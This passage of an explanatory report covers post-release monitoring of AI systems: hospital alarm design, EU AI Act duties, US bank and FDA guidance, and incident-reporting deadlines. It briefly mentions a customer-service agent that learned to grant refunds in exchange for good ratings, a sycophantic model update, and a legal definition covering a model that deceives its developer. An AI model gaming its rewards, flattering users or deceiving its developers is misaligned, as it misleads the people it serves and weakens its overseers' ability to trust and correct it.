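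The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by deciding separately which measures to record and which should trigger alarms. It could record all 20, set alarms on six, and have someone review the other 14 once a month. The reviewer would notice a problem about two weeks after it began, on average, provided the change was large enough to see. That is too slow for a hazard that could kill someone within hours, so any such hazard needs an alarm even if it has never occurred.

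Some checks also add almost nothing to alarm fatigue. For example, a check for new programs that read the assistant's output raises no alarm until someone connects one, and nearly every alarm will be real. The hospital should therefore limit the number of measures that often raise false alarms, rather than the number of rows in its register.

A long period without alarms doesn't show that a check is useless either, because the check may be broken or the hazard may still be dormant. Before removing the check, the hospital can deliberately create the condition it is meant to detect in a test copy of the system, for example by connecting a harmless program to the output. If no alarm follows, the check needs repair. If the alarm sounds and reaches the right person, the hospital has a working safeguard that costs little to keep.

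## Legal duties after release

Hospitals that test their own alarms usually do so by choice. The law also requires some monitoring of AI after release, but as of December 2026 many of the provisions on monitoring either do not apply yet or are non-binding guidance.

### What organisations must watch

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties after release on the providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. They also include AI that is itself a product covered by the older safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment.

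Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse and evaluate new risks that appear in data from actual use. Under Article 72, it must collect those data according to a monitoring plan and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

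Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. A sepsis alarm that retrained itself on the records of treated patients could fall under this rule. A fixed alarm might be subject only to the general duty in Article 9, even though its warnings alter the same records and its developer may use those records to train the next version.

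Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital in the EU therefore cannot assume it may delete these logs after 90 days.

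Deployers may need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find a group that the system is failing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to let them use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require deployers to look for bias.

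American bank supervisors asked for similar monitoring long before the AI Act. In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as a bulletin. According to the OCC (2011), banks should check whether changes in products, clients or markets mean that they need to adjust or replace a model. They should also analyse overrides, cases in which staff reject a model's output, because a high rate often means the model needs revision. The supervisors warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when recent data contain little sign of stress.

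On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and a third agency issued the same text.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to monitor | Products, exposures, activities, clients and markets | The same, and whether the data are still relevant |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
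| Generative AI and agents | No separate treatment | Outside its scope |
| Banks mainly concerned | No size threshold in its passages on validation | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The new text contains a useful idea for latent risk. If a model has too little influence to matter, a bank can limit itself to listing it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that could make it important. The hospital treats hazards that scored close to zero in its register in much the same way. But the Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

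In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework bases the strength of controls on what a system can do and how serious a failure would be. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists ongoing monitoring and procedures to suspend a system among the points examiners may consider. The framework creates no new requirements, so banks have less specific guidance on drift for language models than they had for credit models in 2011.

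### When the European duties start

The European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. A triage assistant that is also a medical device can belong to both groups. Its provider then follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the amendment does not state which date applies, so it is safer to plan for the earlier one.

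The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a common monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If a provider of an Annex III system waits for the template, it will have three months to prepare its monitoring plan.

Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to that type and model until its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

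Suppose a supplier first sells a triage assistant in 2026 and never changes it. If a private hospital bought a copy in 2029, the supplier would have no duty under the Act to monitor it, even if the hospital's patients were completely different from those in the original tests. But if the supplier redesigned the assistant to handle those patients better, the Act's full rules would apply. The exemption spares suppliers the cost of recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason not to fix known weaknesses. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

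On the more natural reading of the law, a provider whose system is on sale in December 2026 does not yet owe the monitoring duties in Articles 72 and 73. Any such system predates the high-risk requirements, and the exemption for older systems covers the Act's rules generally. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the two articles started to apply to AI in certain products. That date has some support, because the postponement covers only part of the Act and these articles are in a different part.

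### Which changes require a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current deployer (European Commission, *Article 43*).

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to the system after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

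To apply this definition, a provider has to find out what the change did. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well in most of its tests. A provider of a high-risk system whose tests missed a similar problem could honestly conclude that its update was not substantial. The case-by-case comparison of old and new versions is therefore useful legal evidence as well as good practice.

A new use is harder to classify. The hospital's telephone line started using the triage assistant without any change to the software. The definition in Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system", which suggests that no modification took place. Under the recital, however, a change of intended purpose is enough by itself. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, so a cautious hospital would ask the supplier whether its assessment covers telephone calls.

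For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment. A provider could meet this condition by limiting what the system may learn and testing it at those limits. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds for good ratings would probably not qualify for this exception, because nobody had planned or assessed that behaviour.

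Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system stays high-risk. A hospital might do this by fine-tuning its assistant. The original supplier then stops being the provider of that version. Under the 2026 amendment, the supplier must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital should check for such a clause before fine-tuning.

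The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. A company that signs it must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation during use, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents with similar models.

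Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update in some cases, including when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. An unchanged model can therefore go without a scheduled check, so the company has to notice on its own if people start using the model differently.

The Code is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties are binding. The European Union notes that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

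California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a narrower trigger. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a phrase the Act does not define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also review their general safety framework every year. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the Act as signed does not require an independent audit.

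### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices whose designs rarely change, but an AI model may need retraining several times a year.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without submitting a new application. The FDA first finalised its guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is dated August 2025.

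The notice of the 2024 version in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the contents of a plan. A hypothetical sepsis alarm for adults, which catches 80% of cases, shows how they fit together:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned change. It will retrain the alarm twice a year on recent adult patients to reduce false alerts, and will not change the inputs or the purpose.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and introduce each new version. It will use 400 new sepsis cases that it has kept out of training. The new version passes only if the lower 95% confidence limit on the share it catches is above 75%.
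3. It assesses the impact of the change. Fewer false alerts would save nurses' time, but retraining might make the alarm miss more older patients, so the plan sets a separate test for them.

If a new version catches 320 of the 400 cases, the lower limit is about 76%, and the version passes this test. If it catches 312, the limit is about 74%, and the manufacturer keeps the old version. The manufacturer agreed to this rule before it knew the result, though the outcome may seem harsh for a difference of eight cases.

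The plan covers a retrained version that passes every test. To extend the alarm to children, the manufacturer would have to ask the FDA for a new review, even if the tests went well, because the plan covers only adults and the extension would change who the device is for.

The plan controls changes that a manufacturer chooses to make but does not by itself require any. When COVID-19 arrived, a manufacturer with such a plan could have retrained the alarm or left it alone. Manufacturers can make the plan more useful by including a measurement that would require them to consider an update.

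In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. Its questions covered drift, data sources, what should prompt closer evaluation, and how clinicians interact with the devices. The request did not create a duty to monitor.

### What organisations must report

Most reporting rules set a deadline that depends on the harm.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
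| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days after awareness |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Most other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health | 15 days after awareness |
| California's 2025 Act | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
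| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |
| US device rules for manufacturers | Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | Usually 30 days after awareness |

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than the deadlines in Article 73. The provider can send an incomplete report first. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because European device law already covers deaths and injuries.

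Providers normally report serious incidents to a national authority. Under an exception in EU law, providers of high-risk systems who also developed the underlying general-purpose model will report to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority. Reports about medical devices and other Annex I products will generally still go to national authorities. The exception could help the AI Office notice when the same model fault causes incidents in several countries, provided that companies recognise those incidents as serious.

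Reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit counted from OpenAI's own record of the breach would have expired by 15 August 2026, and a 15-day limit by 27 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. These rules also require reports to public authorities, which may not own the affected computers.

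California's rule would probably not have covered the breach even if it had happened there. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown. Narrow definitions keep reports of minor faults from overwhelming an authority, but they also exclude many early warnings.

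Two other rules do cover hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. US device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The monitor software fault that dropped patients' oxygen readings might have to be reported under this rule, even though nurses noticed most of the resulting errors in time. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authorities.

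### When the product stays the same

A rule that applies only when someone changes the product does not cover a case like the medicine assistant, which became more dangerous when parents started using it. The regimes differ in how well they cover such cases.

| Regime | Duty when only the surroundings change | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor, reassess the risk and correct problems | Not yet in effect, and exempts older systems with unchanged designs |
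| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Update the risk report if use changes materially | Binds only signatories, and the scheduled update can lapse |
| FDA change control plan | None from the plan itself | Manufacturer decides whether to make a change |
| US bank guidance | Monitor clients, markets and data | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
| California's 2025 Act | Yearly framework review for the largest developers | New model report only after a release or modification |

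If the medicine assistant were a high-risk system under the AI Act, it would not need a new conformity assessment just because parents started using it. The software has not changed, and neither has its purpose, unless the provider had limited it to questions about adults. The provider would still have to monitor the assistant and reassess the risk. It could formally comply by tracking overall accuracy, which barely changes in this example, so children's protection depends on whether the monitoring plan counts questions about them.

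Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned certain AI systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider of a general image generator can avoid the ban if it has adequate safeguards, which must include ways to "correct observed or reported misuse". If users discover a new way past the filter, the provider may have to respond even though its model has not changed. The rule covers only these harms, but it shows that legislators can tie a duty to changes in how people use a system.

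Legislators have practical reasons to prefer product changes as triggers for legal duties. A provider chooses when to release an update, and an inspector can find the date in a log. A change in who uses the system may take a year, and the provider and the inspector may disagree about when it became important. They could settle this in advance by agreeing on a measurement and a limit, as the triage hospital did for the share of children among its patients.

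Article 72 does not prescribe such limits, but a provider can include them in its monitoring plan. The Commission could encourage this in the voluntary template due in September 2027 by asking each provider which conditions its release evidence covers, how it will measure them, and what values will prompt it to retest the system. An inspector could then check the provider's measurements against its own limits without having to prove that the product had changed.
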